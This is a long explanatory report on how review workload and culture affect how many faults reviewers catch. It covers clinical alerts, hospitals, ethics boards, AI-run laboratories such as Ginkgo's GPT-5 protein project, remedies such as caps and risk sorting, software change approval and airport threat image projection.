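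Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of images, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. Others have blamed the physical habit of pressing the "absent" key. Caruso and colleagues cite work in which forcing people to wait before answering reduced the shift towards "absent" responses, but according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier set of experiments by Wolfe's group found no benefit from slower responses.

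### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Doctors who prescribe on a computer get warnings about dangerous drug combinations and reminders about overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier review which found that doctors override between 49 and 96 per cent of these alerts. People often attribute this to "alert fatigue", a term that covers at least two things. Clinicians might be getting too much information at once, or they might gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times.

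Ancker and colleagues tried to separate the two using records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City, who received nearly 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts between January 2010 and June 2013.

Clinicians accepted a 30 per cent smaller share of reminders for each additional reminder they got per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that a clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of all reminders were such repeats.

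Clinicians with heavier workloads, measured by patients or visits, were no more likely to ignore reminders. Response to new reminders also did not generally decline over time. Of the six reminders that the researchers could follow for long enough, only one showed an early peak and then a decline. It was for flu vaccination, which more patients have already had by the end of the season. In another study, however, the response rate to alerts for recruiting patients into a clinical trial fell steadily from about 50 per cent to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

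For these clinicians, the total number of visits mattered less than how many messages arrived at once and how many of them were worth reading. This suggests that reviewers' fatigue doesn't depend only on how many items they handle. Engineers at a plant with a modest number of change requests could still learn to skim if each request came with 40 checklist questions that almost never applied.

Ancker and colleagues couldn't tell which overrides were mistakes. A doctor who dismisses a warning about a drug that the patient has taken safely for years is probably right. The study compared clinicians with one another instead of changing what they saw, so patients with complicated illnesses may explain some of the pattern. Clinicians also accepted fewer than 1 per cent of drug alerts, which left little room for acceptance to fall further.

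A smaller study that they cite comes closest to measuring a catch rate. Experts read patients' charts and judged whether doctors had been wrong to override drug-interaction warnings. The only factor linked to wrong overrides was the number of noncritical alerts shown at the same time.

Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported quickly dismissing alerts that popped up when they opened a patient's chart to do something else. Reviewers may treat an approval request the same way when it interrupts other work, and in software it nearly always does.

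### Hospital staff who speed up

The model divides a fixed number of minutes, but people under pressure also work faster, stay later and get tired. Hospital records are good enough to show all three, and they include what happened to the patient.

Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, studied 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients at one US teaching hospital. When the unit had 10 per cent more patients to care for, stays were about 20 per cent shorter. Doctors may simply have sent people home early to free up beds. But the hospital's porters, who can't cut a trip short, also sped up when they were busy, though only by about 3 per cent.

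A busy week had a statistically significant effect on deaths in hospital, but a single busy day did not. The researchers measured "overwork" as the load above its usual level over the preceding seven days. A 10 per cent increase in overwork went with about 2.2 more deaths per 100 patients, compared with an average of 6.8. Overwork also made stays longer, so the gain in speed didn't last.

If reviewers respond in the same way, a plant could get through a short surge with little damage and then do worse in the following weeks. In the model, $t$ would fall first, and later $k$ would fall too, because a tired engineer finds less in each minute. This is speculation about engineers, and the evidence on surgery is also uncertain because it comes from one hospital's records. Kc and Terwiesch adjusted for 19 medical risk factors, but a run of difficult patients could still have both filled the unit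 and raised the death rate.

Crowding can slow some parts of the work even as staff try to speed up others. In *Doctors Under Load*, Batt and Terwiesch (2012) found that when an emergency department was busy, collecting laboratory samples and placing the first order took longer, while staff changed their clinical decisions to move patients along. A reviewer waiting for a drawing from an equally busy colleague may also try to save time elsewhere, and the easiest part of the job to shorten is their own thinking.

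### What a second signature adds

Plants and research boards often respond to doubts about a review by asking more people to sign. The model gives a rather discouraging answer about whether this works. If one engineer examines a request for 30 minutes, the chance of missing a fault is $e^{-1}$, or 37 per cent. If two engineers examine it independently for 15 minutes each, the chance that both miss it is

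$$e^{-0.5} \times e^{-0.5} = e^{-1},$$

which is exactly the same. Two full half-hours would cut it to 14 per cent, but then the plant could handle only 40 requests a month. A second signature helps when it brings more time or different knowledge, such as an electrical engineer looking at a mechanical engineer's plan.

Real reviewers aren't independent either. In Anthropic's test, people were less likely to refuse the dangerous commands that the automated classifier had also missed. Neither knew what the other had decided, so the overlap arose because some faults are hard for everyone to spot, not because one trusted the other.

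Trust in other people's checks makes detection worse. A signer who knows that five others will look may reasonably spend less time on a change, and if all six reason this way, they will all sign after reading very little. Something like this happened at Irving Oil, where final approvers passed changes without reading the reviews, and at Geismar, where the 2011 hazard team relied on a record of seals that nobody had checked. On research boards, most members left the discussion to the chair and the assigned readers.

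Experiments on the subject are scarce. Wolfe's group had two people work together on the same search for rare targets, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists this among the measures that failed to improve detection. That was a short laboratory task, and two friends looking at one screen differ greatly from a mechanical engineer and an operator who each know something the other doesn't. None of the cases compares one signer with several on the same faulty requests, so the size of the effect in change review is unknown.

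### Tired judges and a disputed result

Many people first hear of decision fatigue through a 2011 study of Israeli parole judges. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso found that, across more than 1,000 rulings, judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65 per cent again after a food break.

The result is much weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that the order of cases wasn't random. Prisoners without lawyers usually came last, and they were less likely to succeed anyway. Glöckner later showed by simulation that scheduling could produce much of the drop. Granting parole takes longer than refusing it, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break will end each session with refusals.

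The parole judges drifted towards refusal, which was their easy option, so even at face value the study wouldn't predict that tired reviewers approve more. For a patent examiner or a plant engineer, approving is usually easier, because an objection needs an explanation. The general lesson, if there is one, is that people short of time or energy do whatever takes the least work, and an institution can influence which option that is.

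### Gradual decline or a tipping point

In the simple model, every extra request lowers detection a little, even when volume is low. The patent figures seem to fit this pattern, since examiners' grant rates rose at each promotion as their hours fell, and standards did not collapse at any single grade. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), detection followed the logarithm of how often a target appeared, so it also fell steadily as targets became rarer, though steeply for the rarest items.

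*Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2013) used the records of 82,280 seriously ill patients in 83 German hospitals to compare deaths in the first week with how full each department was. Here, by contrast, deaths did not rise with occupancy until it passed 92.5 per cent, and then they rose quickly. About 17 per cent of patients were in a department that passed this point, and the researchers attributed one in seven of their deaths to crowding.

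The researchers explain the threshold as the point where hospitals run out of ways to cope with more patients. Until then, managers call in temporary staff and cancel planned operations, nurses work harder and put the sickest patients first, and patients are reasonably safe. Beyond it, staff cut corners with seriously ill patients too, and stress makes them more likely to err. Doctors in a full hospital also send the healthier patients home, which leaves a sicker group behind, but the researchers adjusted for this.

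An approval office has similar reserves. The New Orleans engineer worked weekends, and busy research boards hired administrators. Both patterns could be true at once, with each reviewer's attention declining gradually while overtime hides the effect from everyone else until reviewers can't work any more hours. Managers who plan to add reviewers when they see quality slip would then see it late.

A tipping point might also help explain why Bell and colleagues found little difference between the busier and quieter halves of research boards. Perhaps only the most crowded boards had passed it. But the result would be the same if being busy did no harm, and nobody has looked for a tipping point in change reviews.

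We can't tell from the Claude Code test whether detection falls gradually or suddenly, because Anthropic reported catch rates for only two stages of a session.

### Where culture or incentives explain more

The volume of requests does not explain several of the worst approvals well. At Macondo, the official who allowed the deep cement plug lacked the expertise to question it. The two Australian offshore operators appear to have made up their minds beforehand, and Coast IRB was selling fast reviews to its sponsors. Some of these reviewers could have used more time, but there is little reason to think it would have changed their decisions.

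Geismar probably belongs with them, but nobody reported how busy the managers were. Irving Oil is a mixed case. Overloaded experts were a problem there, but the approvers who passed intolerable risks already had the experts' warnings on file.

Even in the Claude Code test, which has some of the best evidence of fatigue, fatigue was probably not the main reason testers approved the dangerous command. The great majority already approved it early in a session. They had little stake in the code, and refusing would only have slowed them down.

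Comparing the same reviewers in busy and quiet periods can separate the effect of volume from that of culture. If volume is the cause, they should find more of the problems when they have fewer requests. If they sign just as carelessly in a quiet month, hiring more reviewers won't help. Of the cases here, only the patent study makes this comparison.

The two causes can also reinforce each other. A department that signs late during one overloaded year may find that nothing bad happens and keep signing late after the workload drops. An investigator who arrived ten years later would find staff signing late despite a light workload, and would reasonably blame the culture.

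## Human sign-off on AI-planned experiments: volumes, predictions and limits of the comparison

Laboratories where AI plans the experiments are too new to have careless habits left over from an overloaded year long ago, but they can generate far more requests than a refinery. In six months, a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran about 36,000 reactions designed by OpenAI's model GPT-5. Irving Oil's refinery would have handled about 1,000 change requests in that time.

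The published accounts don't describe anyone approving those reactions one by one. People set the limits on what GPT-5 could ask for, and software checked each design against them. Other laboratories work similarly, so the person who signs off often approves a series of experiments that nobody will read individually.

### 36,000 reactions in six rounds

Ginkgo runs a cloud laboratory in Boston, where robots carry out experiments that customers specify through software. The project was about cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, cell contents and other chemicals instead of in living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report that the best mixture made a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous best of $698.

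GPT-5 designed the experiments one plate at a time. A plate is a tray with 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures in four wells apiece, and the other wells held standards and controls. Before a plate ran, software checked its layout, controls and number of repeats, and whether the reagents and volumes were permitted. Some designs failed these checks, so the team generated twice as many as it needed. The robots then mixed, incubated and measured the reactions, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

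OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures, 580 plates and six rounds. Smith and colleagues report much the same totals for the whole project but attribute only 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures to the six rounds, and their counts for individual rounds add up to 28,008 mixtures. The last three rounds covered about 15,000 mixtures in two months.

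Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that controlled the robots, prepared and loaded the reagents, monitored the equipment remotely, and fixed problems with the chemistry. When GPT-5 wrote in its notes on the first round that repeats of the same mixture varied too much, the staff changed some stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately.

People were less involved in choosing among the valid designs. In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as the project's "principal investigator", critiqued each design and GPT-5's reasons for it. The next two rounds used no scoring. For the last round, human experts wrote a rubric for grading GPT-5's reasoning.

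### What people approve elsewhere

A University of Toronto laboratory asked for one human approval per campaign. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent use a chemical analyzer and 28 small samples to find which oxidant produced the most dye. The agent drafted the campaign's limits, including the method, the number of injections into the analyzer and the samples it could use. A researcher approved the limits and separately switched on the agent's access to the instrument.

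After that, the agent could choose and submit measurements without further sign-off. During the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, nearly eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 samples and analyzed 16 results. Automatic checks refused or deferred 12 of its 465 tool calls (requests to use software or the instrument), mostly for practical reasons such as a full queue. None of the checks screened for chemically hazardous experiments, but that mattered little here because people had designed and prepared the samples.

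About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every sample and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign record without passing through the approval step.

Robots in the A-Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, make and test new materials overnight with nobody present. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, says the lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. An AI agent proposes the next round of experiments, but people set the direction and decide what to test. If a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it remotely.

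Google keeps people closer to the individual run. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes agents that design molecules, test them on laboratory robots and learn from the results. Before a run, a simulation rejects movements that could cause a collision and reagent combinations that could react dangerously, according to *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026). 张 (2026) reported in *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来*, published in China's Science and Technology Daily, that researchers still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robots. Google calls the system a research prototype.

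A person can also approve single commands. *PUDA* (2026) describes a system in which an agent may wait for permission before it moves an instrument, applies a voltage, heats a reactor or uses up samples. This is the arrangement most like Claude Code's permission prompts.

A paying customer's last approval may cover only the price. Ginkgo Cloud Lab publishes instructions for AI agents to fetch its list of services, submit an order with the customer's email address, and receive a link to a payment page. The cheapest protein tests cost $39 a sample. Ginkgo may review the science separately, but the customer could easily pay for an experiment knowing its price and not what it involves.

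US rules mostly leave human sign-off to the laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November, notes that autonomous laboratories can run with "minimal to no active human participation" and describes no rule requiring a person to approve what they do. It covers two new federal policies. The July 2026 policy restricts dangerous gain-of-function research, including work that began as a computer design. The 5 November policy requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must check the customer and the sequence.

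As the Congressional Research Service describes them, neither policy limits how many designs one person may approve. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) proposes verifying the identities of cloud laboratories' customers and forming a security consortium, neither of which would set such a limit. These policies and proposals could stop a malicious customer or a dangerous DNA order, but they would do little about a well-meaning researcher who approves a faulty plate. Older requirements, such as biosafety committee approval of the protocol, still apply.

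### Three thousand hours, or thirty minutes

The amount of human review depends heavily on what counts as one request. The table assumes the same five minutes of review for each possible unit in the Ginkgo project.

| A person approves | Decisions | Total time | Mixtures per decision | Time per mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each mixture | 36,000 | 3,000 hours | 1 | 5 minutes |
| Each plate | 580 | 48 hours | about 62 | about 5 seconds |
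| Each round | 6 | 30 minutes | 6,000 | 0.05 seconds |

Reviewing every mixture would have required about three full-time people for six months, and nearly four during the last three rounds, whereas one person could have reviewed every plate in a little over a week in total.

Five minutes is too short to check a round properly. If a reviewer spent an eight-hour day on each of the six rounds, the total would again be 48 hours, or about five seconds per mixture. Approving larger units is manageable mainly because the reviewer stops reading the individual designs. That may be fine if software has already checked them, or if reading a few gives a good idea of the rest.

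### What the earlier cases predict

These predictions apply to laboratories that require human approval and whose AI systems plan experiments faster than the laboratory adds reviewers. The percentages are rough estimates of how likely each prediction is to come true.

Reviewers will spend less time on each design (90 per cent). Busy research boards already gave each study less of their members' time, and AI can increase the number of designs much faster than those boards' caseloads ever grew. Some informal review will disappear too. PNNL (2026), a US national laboratory, says that setting up an experiment on one of its robots could take a scientist and an engineer weeks of discussion. Its AI system AutoLabs now writes the robot's instructions quickly, although an expert still has to be involved (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Inside AutoLabs*). Those weeks were mostly a nuisance, but they gave the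 engineer time to notice a bad step.

There is a 70 per cent chance that the number of faults reviewers catch will level off while the number they miss grows. This prediction follows from the search model in the previous section, whose extreme case was 8,000 requests a month. Ginkgo's last three rounds averaged about 7,600 mixtures a month, so that case is already realistic. The main reason for doubt is that the search model holds the share of faulty requests constant. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer AI models may make fewer mistakes. If better AI models and better checks remove faults faster than the volume grows, the number missed could fall even as reviewers read less.

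There is a 55 per cent chance that idle robots will create pressure to approve work after it has started. The Geismar plant restarted before anyone had filed the paperwork for its new valves, and a robot that works all night gives people a similar reason to start before approval. If each of the 13 samples in Toronto's long quiet stretch had needed its own signature, the analyzer would have sat idle or someone would have had to approve requests at odd hours.

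Confidence is lower here because software can block a run that has no recorded approval, which a paper form can't do. In Toronto, the software blocked an injection that the agent requested before the researcher had enabled access. Under pressure, people may instead widen approvals once the work is under way. The Toronto researcher who had approved the campaign later increased it from 20 injections to 30. The change was harmless, but it shows how easily an approval can be widened.

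Reviewers will also face less pressure where the robots are the bottleneck. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some plates incubated for up to 30 hours instead of the intended 20, a delay that faster approval would not have prevented.

Requests will drift towards easier categories (75 per cent), as they did with "replacements in kind" at plants and allow-rules in Claude Code. Laboratories will probably fit new work under an old approval by calling it a repeat, an optimization or method development. The Toronto agent made 11 injections before the researcher approved the campaign, and these did not count towards its limit. Nothing suggests that anyone was avoiding review, but a hurried laboratory could do a great deal of work under one of these headings.

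Review of whole plates will hold up better than review of single steps (65 per cent). Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single commands, but the stronger argument is about numbers. If each mixture has ten separately dispensed ingredients, one plate needs

$$78 \times 4 \times 10 = 3{,}120 \text{ dispensing steps,}$$

and 580 plates need about 1.8 million. Five seconds on each step would take 2,500 hours, and the reviewer would learn very little from being told that 50 nanoliters of ribose will go into well C7. A list of everything on the plate at least shows what the experiment is for. Single-step approval still makes sense for the rare step that is dangerous in itself, such as heating a reactor.

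### Why a protein reaction is not a propane valve

The comparison with chemical plants is weakest for experiments like Ginkgo's, where the laboratory lost only a plate when a design was wrong. The reactions had a volume of 20 microliters, less than a drop of water, and many of the mixtures differed mainly in their proportions.

Smith and colleagues report that only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. Reviewing all 29,527 mixtures at five minutes each would have taken about 2,460 hours, or more than 1,200 hours for each flawed plate, assuming reviewers caught both. That would have been an unreasonable use of reviewers' time, and reviewers asked to do it would have learned to skim.

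Software can also check much more of a plate design than of a refinery change request. A request to change a valve contains drawings and free text, whereas a plate design is a list of reagents and volumes that a program can check completely every time. Reviewer fatigue therefore matters only for faults that no rule covers, and a team that discovers a new kind of fault can often write a rule for it.

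Mistakes also come to light sooner. The valves at Geismar were in place for 12 years before someone heated the wrong vessel, while a plate of protein reactions gives results in a day or two. 张 reports that in one of Google's experiments, the system identified what appeared to be a better molecule, but a test with controls showed that the molecule did not really recognize its target. A person reading the original design might well have reached the same wrong conclusion.

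These points apply less to laboratories that handle reactive chemicals or pathogens. *Safe-SDL* (2026) notes that traditional laboratory safety assumes a person will be present and able to intervene at critical points. If nobody is in the room when the robot mixes the chemicals, the approval may be the last chance for a person to stop the experiment.

### The same mistake in every well

Both of Ginkgo's flawed plates passed the automatic checks. On one, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, so the reactions exceeded their intended volume. The team then added a rule against this. On the other, GPT-5's code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanoliters to microliters. The only variable ingredients that ended up in that plate's experimental mixtures were glucose and ribose, and none of the mixtures made any protein.

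A plant engineer who misjudges one valve has usually made one bad request, but a bug in an AI system's code can spoil everything it designs that day. This makes the damage larger, but it also makes the fault much easier to find by sampling. Suppose 0.4 per cent of mixtures are faulty, about the same as Ginkgo's share of flawed plates. If the faults are scattered at random,

$$1-(1-0.004)^{78} \approx 27\%$$

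of plates contain at least one, and a reviewer who reads one mixture per plate sees only one in 78 of them. If the faults fill whole plates instead, the same quick look lands on a faulty mixture every time. Anyone who knew the chemistry would have seen that two sugars were not enough.

Faults that don't ruin the result are more worrying. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes software for checking robot protocols, points out that no human can audit every well at scale, and that a silent failure feeds bad data into the model that plans the next experiments. A reagent at half its intended strength might make a good mixture look mediocre, and the AI would then avoid it in later rounds. Ginkgo's count of two flawed plates is therefore a minimum, as it includes only faults bad enough for someone to notice.

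Subtler problems can last a long time, as they did with the A-Lab. A 2023 paper in Nature reported that the lab's robots had made dozens of new materials within days. According to Sisson, the paper was later corrected after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims. Checking the results took people much longer than the robots had taken to produce them.

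### Good reasons for bad designs

AI systems can also explain their requests with almost no effort. GPT-5 wrote laboratory notes on its results, its hypotheses and the reagents it wanted to try next. It suggested so many reagents that the team asked it to rank them, then bought those that were commercially available. This was a reasonable way to choose sugars and salts, but it would be a bad way to choose anything hazardous, because the people in charge were relying on a summary written by the requester.

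A persuasive explanation may be weak evidence of a design's quality. The AI "principal investigator" judged GPT-5's justifications along with its designs, yet some of the best mixtures came from designs to which it had given low scores. Smith and colleagues could not establish whether the scores were useful. They were trying to predict good results rather than detect dangerous ones, and the judge was a model, so this is only indirect evidence about human reviewers.

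Joy Jiao, who leads life-sciences research at OpenAI, says of designing the best experiment that "it's hard to generate a solution, and it's also really hard to verify" (quoted in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*). A reviewer who can't easily check a design will be tempted to check whether the explanation sounds right. BP got its deep cement plug approved with 40 words of reasons and a phone call. An AI system can write 400 plausible words for every plate, and may answer the reviewer's obvious questions before the reviewer has thought about the design. It isn't known whether such explanations lower the catch rate, but a laboratory could test this by showing reviewers the same faulty designs with and without them.

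### Records that would test the predictions

Laboratories run by software already record much of the data needed to test the five predictions. Toronto's system keeps an ordered log of the agent's requests and their results. To test all five, a laboratory would also have to record when each reviewer opened and approved a design, and occasionally plant a faulty design that software would block from running.

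| Prediction | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Less time per design | The same reviewers spend less time on each design in months with more of them | Time per design holds steady because the laboratory adds reviewers or limits requests |
| Catches level off, misses grow | Reviewers stop a smaller share of planted faults in busy months, and staff find more faults after runs | The catch rate holds, or faults found after runs decline as volume grows |
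| Approval after the start | Runs begin before their approval, or people widen limits mid-run, more often when robots would otherwise be idle | Both remain rare even when the robots run out of approved work |
| Drift to easier categories | More work goes through as repeats or under old approvals, and audits find that some of it doesn't belong there | The share grows, but audits find that the work fits |
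| Plates hold up better than steps | Reviewers catch more of the same planted faults per hour when they see whole plates, even late in a session | They do as well or better with single steps |

A laboratory would need to plant about 100 faults in busy months and another 100 in quiet ones to reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 60 to 40 per cent. Ginkgo ran about 80 plates a month during the six rounds, so a single laboratory that reviews whole plates would struggle to plant enough faults without its reviewers noticing. Several laboratories would probably have to pool their results.

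## Remedies: matching intake to reviewers, sorting by risk and testing the reviewers

If reviewers miss more faults when they are busy, the obvious remedy is to send them fewer requests. An institution can limit how many requests reach its reviewers or how many each requester may send, but only the first limit guarantees reviewers time for each request.

### Caps on meetings and caps on authors

Northwestern University in Chicago had four ethics boards for biomedical research, each meeting in a different week. Each board took every project that arrived by its deadline, so some averaged 28 submissions a meeting and another averaged 15. According to Relias Media's *Reduce IRB meeting length with even slate*, the university capped each meeting at 20 projects and sent the overflow to the next board. The busiest board's meetings became 22 minutes shorter on average, and new projects did not have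 to wait.

Shorter meetings don't necessarily mean better reviews. If the busiest board used to spend two and a half hours on 28 projects, the change raised its time per project from 5.4 minutes to 6.4, but if it used to spend only one hour, the time per project fell slightly. The reported gains are in meeting time and waiting time, and no increase in problems found was reported.

The cap also worked because the other boards had room. Four meetings of 20 projects each can handle 80 per round. If 100 arrive every round, the cap still protects the reviewers' time, but the queue grows by 20 each time.

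The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, limited the requesters instead, allowing each author at most five papers for its 2027 edition. The organisers explain in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools let people write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new policies. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions.

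There might have been more papers without the limit, which at least one listed author reached. But a limit per author does little to hold down the total when the number of authors can grow. 333 people could have written all 1,665 papers without breaking the rule. The programme committee's 99 members would each have to read about 17 papers even if every paper got only one reader.

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, set a limit of 20 papers per author for 2027, although fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors had exceeded that number the year before. Its other limit is more interesting. Authors may submit only one paper on which nobody is qualified to review other people's work. About 20 per cent of the 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40 per cent of those came from people who had submitted several such papers. The rule would therefore have removed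 less than

$$0.20 \times 0.40 = 8\%$$

of that year's submissions. STOC's organisers report that ICLR's submissions then tripled, from 20,000 to 60,000, though the larger figure may include papers that ICLR later removed for exceeding the limits.

Still, the idea behind the rule is good, because it ties the number of requests to the number of people who can review them. A refinery could similarly require each department that files changes to contribute review hours. The conference's organisers worry that qualified researchers will lend their names to papers they did not work on. A department could also cheat, by sending its least useful engineer.

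A cap on the number of requests also gives people a reason to combine several changes into one request, so a plant that limits each unit to ten a month may get ten very long ones. A plant also can't reject excess safety repairs at random, as ICLR can with papers.

### What more reviewers would cost

In the search model used earlier, a plant has 40 hours of review time a month, enough for 80 half-hour reviews. At 800 requests a month, it would need 400 hours, or about two and a half full-time engineers. If four specialists had to review each request, it would need ten engineers, which is a lot for reviewing paperwork but not obviously too many for a plant at risk of an explosion. At 8,000 requests a month, it would need 100.

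The Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle added a third ethics board when its caseload reached 1,200 studies, up from about 700 in 2001, according to Relias Media's *IRB director offers guidelines for running a more efficient office*. The addition cut each board's share from 600 studies to 400, which was still more than the 350 or so that each of the two original boards had in 2001.

The office's assistant director suggested about 157 protocols per full-time staff member as a reasonable load. She based this on how manageable the work felt to staff, not on how many faults the boards caught. The office also saved time by automating clerical work. New software assembled the agenda for expedited reviews in about 30 seconds, a task that had taken one person three days. Automation is probably the easiest way to add capacity, but it helps only where clerical work takes up the time of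 people who could be reviewing.

Even with more money, finding and training expert reviewers takes time. Irving Oil had too few people who could lead hazard studies, and the offshore regulator struggled to compete with oil companies' salaries. New reviewers also need training, usually from the people who are already overloaded. If an experienced engineer spent 15 minutes rechecking each of a trainee's 40 monthly reviews, that would take ten hours a month, a quarter of the plant's original review time. Hiring therefore works best before a surge. ICLR's organisers similarly say that in fast-growing fields, newcomers can outnumber the experts able to judge their work.

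### Sorting 800 requests by risk

Reviewers can also divide the same hours differently. In the model, 800 requests a month contain 16 faulty ones, and reviewers who give each request three minutes catch 1.5 of them. Now suppose the plant can identify 40 requests that contain half the faults, and spends half its time on them. Each of the 40 gets 30 minutes, while the other 760 get about 1.6 minutes each. Reviewers then catch

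$$8\left(1-e^{-30/30}\right)+8\left(1-e^{-1.58/30}\right)\approx 5.1+0.4=5.5$$

faulty requests a month, more than three times as many, without any extra staff. They still miss 10.5, so sorting is no substitute for a manageable workload. But if the 40 requests include the changes most likely to kill someone, the gain is larger than the total suggests, because misses in that group fall from 7.2 to 2.9.

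All this depends on who sorts the changes. Requesters know their own changes best, but they have the most to gain from calling them routine. The table shows what happens when the labels are wrong and reviewers still divide their time equally between the two groups.

| How the plant labels requests | Requests labelled high-risk | Faulty requests among them | Caught a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sorting | – | – | 1.5 |
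| Correctly | 40 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Half of the eight faulty high-risk requests pass as routine | 40 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Labels are no better than chance | 40 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Every faulty request passes as routine | 40 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Cautious staff label 160 extra requests high-risk | 200 | 9.7 | 2.2 |

Sorting with moderately bad risk labels is still better than not sorting. The gain disappears when only about 1.2 of the 16 faulty requests are in the high-risk group, and below that number sorting does harm. Labeling too many requests high-risk also loses most of the gain, because each request in that group then gets only six minutes.

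People do get the risk labels wrong. In the undercover test that Kutz describes, a single false claim of regulatory clearance moved a significant-risk device into an easier category.

An independent screener could spend a minute checking each label. That would use 800 of the 2,400 minutes and, if it made all the labels correct, reviewers would catch 4.2 faulty requests instead of 5.5, but the plant would no longer have to trust the requesters. In the model, reviewers catch the most faulty requests, 6.9, when they spend all their time on the 40 high-risk requests. But then nobody would review requests labelled routine, and requesters would soon notice.

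Records from banks, insurers and other financial firms suggest that real sorting is much less accurate than in the example. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority examined more than a million technology changes made in 2019. Its *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) reports that the changes firms classed as "major" were roughly 7 or 8 per cent of the total and caused 2,600 of 13,767 incidents, or 19 per cent. If a plant's labels were that accurate, it would put about 60 of its 800 requests in the high-risk group, and that group would contain three of the 16 faulty requests. If reviewers spent half their time on the group, the number of faulty requests they caught would rise only from 1.5 to 2.2.

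This probably understates how well the firms sorted. They reviewed major changes more closely, which kept some faulty ones from becoming incidents. An incident caused by a major change may also do more damage. But a plant should check how many of its past problems came from changes it had labelled high-risk before it relies on the labels.

### Fewer approvals in software

Many companies send software changes to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists outside the team that wrote the code. DORA, a research programme on software delivery now at Google Cloud, found that outside approval slowed releases, and found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes.

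DORA's *Streamlining change approval* explains how heavy approval processes might increase failures. Teams that wait long for permission release more changes at once, and a large release can do more damage. DORA still recommends that another developer review each change while the code is being written, with automated tests to catch common faults and closer scrutiny for high-risk changes.

The evidence comes mainly from surveys. The *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) drew on six years of work and data from more than 31,000 professionals, and grouped teams statistically by how well they delivered software. Respondents estimated the percentage of changes that failed in the main application they worked on, according to the survey question quoted in LaunchDarkly's *Top 3 takeaways from the State of DevOps 2019 report*. Someone who dislikes the approval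 board may not estimate very carefully, and a team may never learn about some of its failures.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. An analysis of DORA's surveys from 2014 to 2017 found no correlation between outside approval and the failure rate. But Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, which cites that analysis approvingly, notes that some companies set up boards after a series of failed releases. If a board brought such a company's failure rate down to the average, a survey would find no difference between that company and those without boards.

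Other evidence partly supports DORA. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that sending every change to a board did not correlate with fewer failures, although effective change management in general correlated strongly with more reliable systems. In the UK records, boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Firms that released smaller changes more often had fewer problems, as DORA would predict. But firms that described more of their work as DevOps, the fast, automated style of delivery that DORA studies, had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA warns that the sample of 23 firms was too small for a definite conclusion.

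Even if DORA is right about software, a chemical plant should be careful about copying software practice. A team can often reverse a bad release within minutes, and monitoring may reveal the fault before many users notice. The valves at Williams Geismar produced no such warning for 12 years, and the explosion was irreversible. Also, because a failure rate counts common problems, the surveys would have almost no chance of detecting the benefit if outside review prevented one fatal accident in 50,000 changes.

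DORA's findings apply better to experiments like Ginkgo's protein reactions, where mistakes usually do little harm and are soon noticed. For those experiments, automatic checks and a colleague's quick look may well be enough. The findings are a much weaker reason to remove outside approval from work with pathogens or explosive chemicals.

### Planted threats at airport checkpoints

Airports have used seeded tests for years. Software called threat image projection inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and notifies the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. Many countries require it. Airports that adopted it had higher detection rates than those that had not, according to research cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. Performance data from the system are classified, so outsiders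 can't easily check how much it helps.

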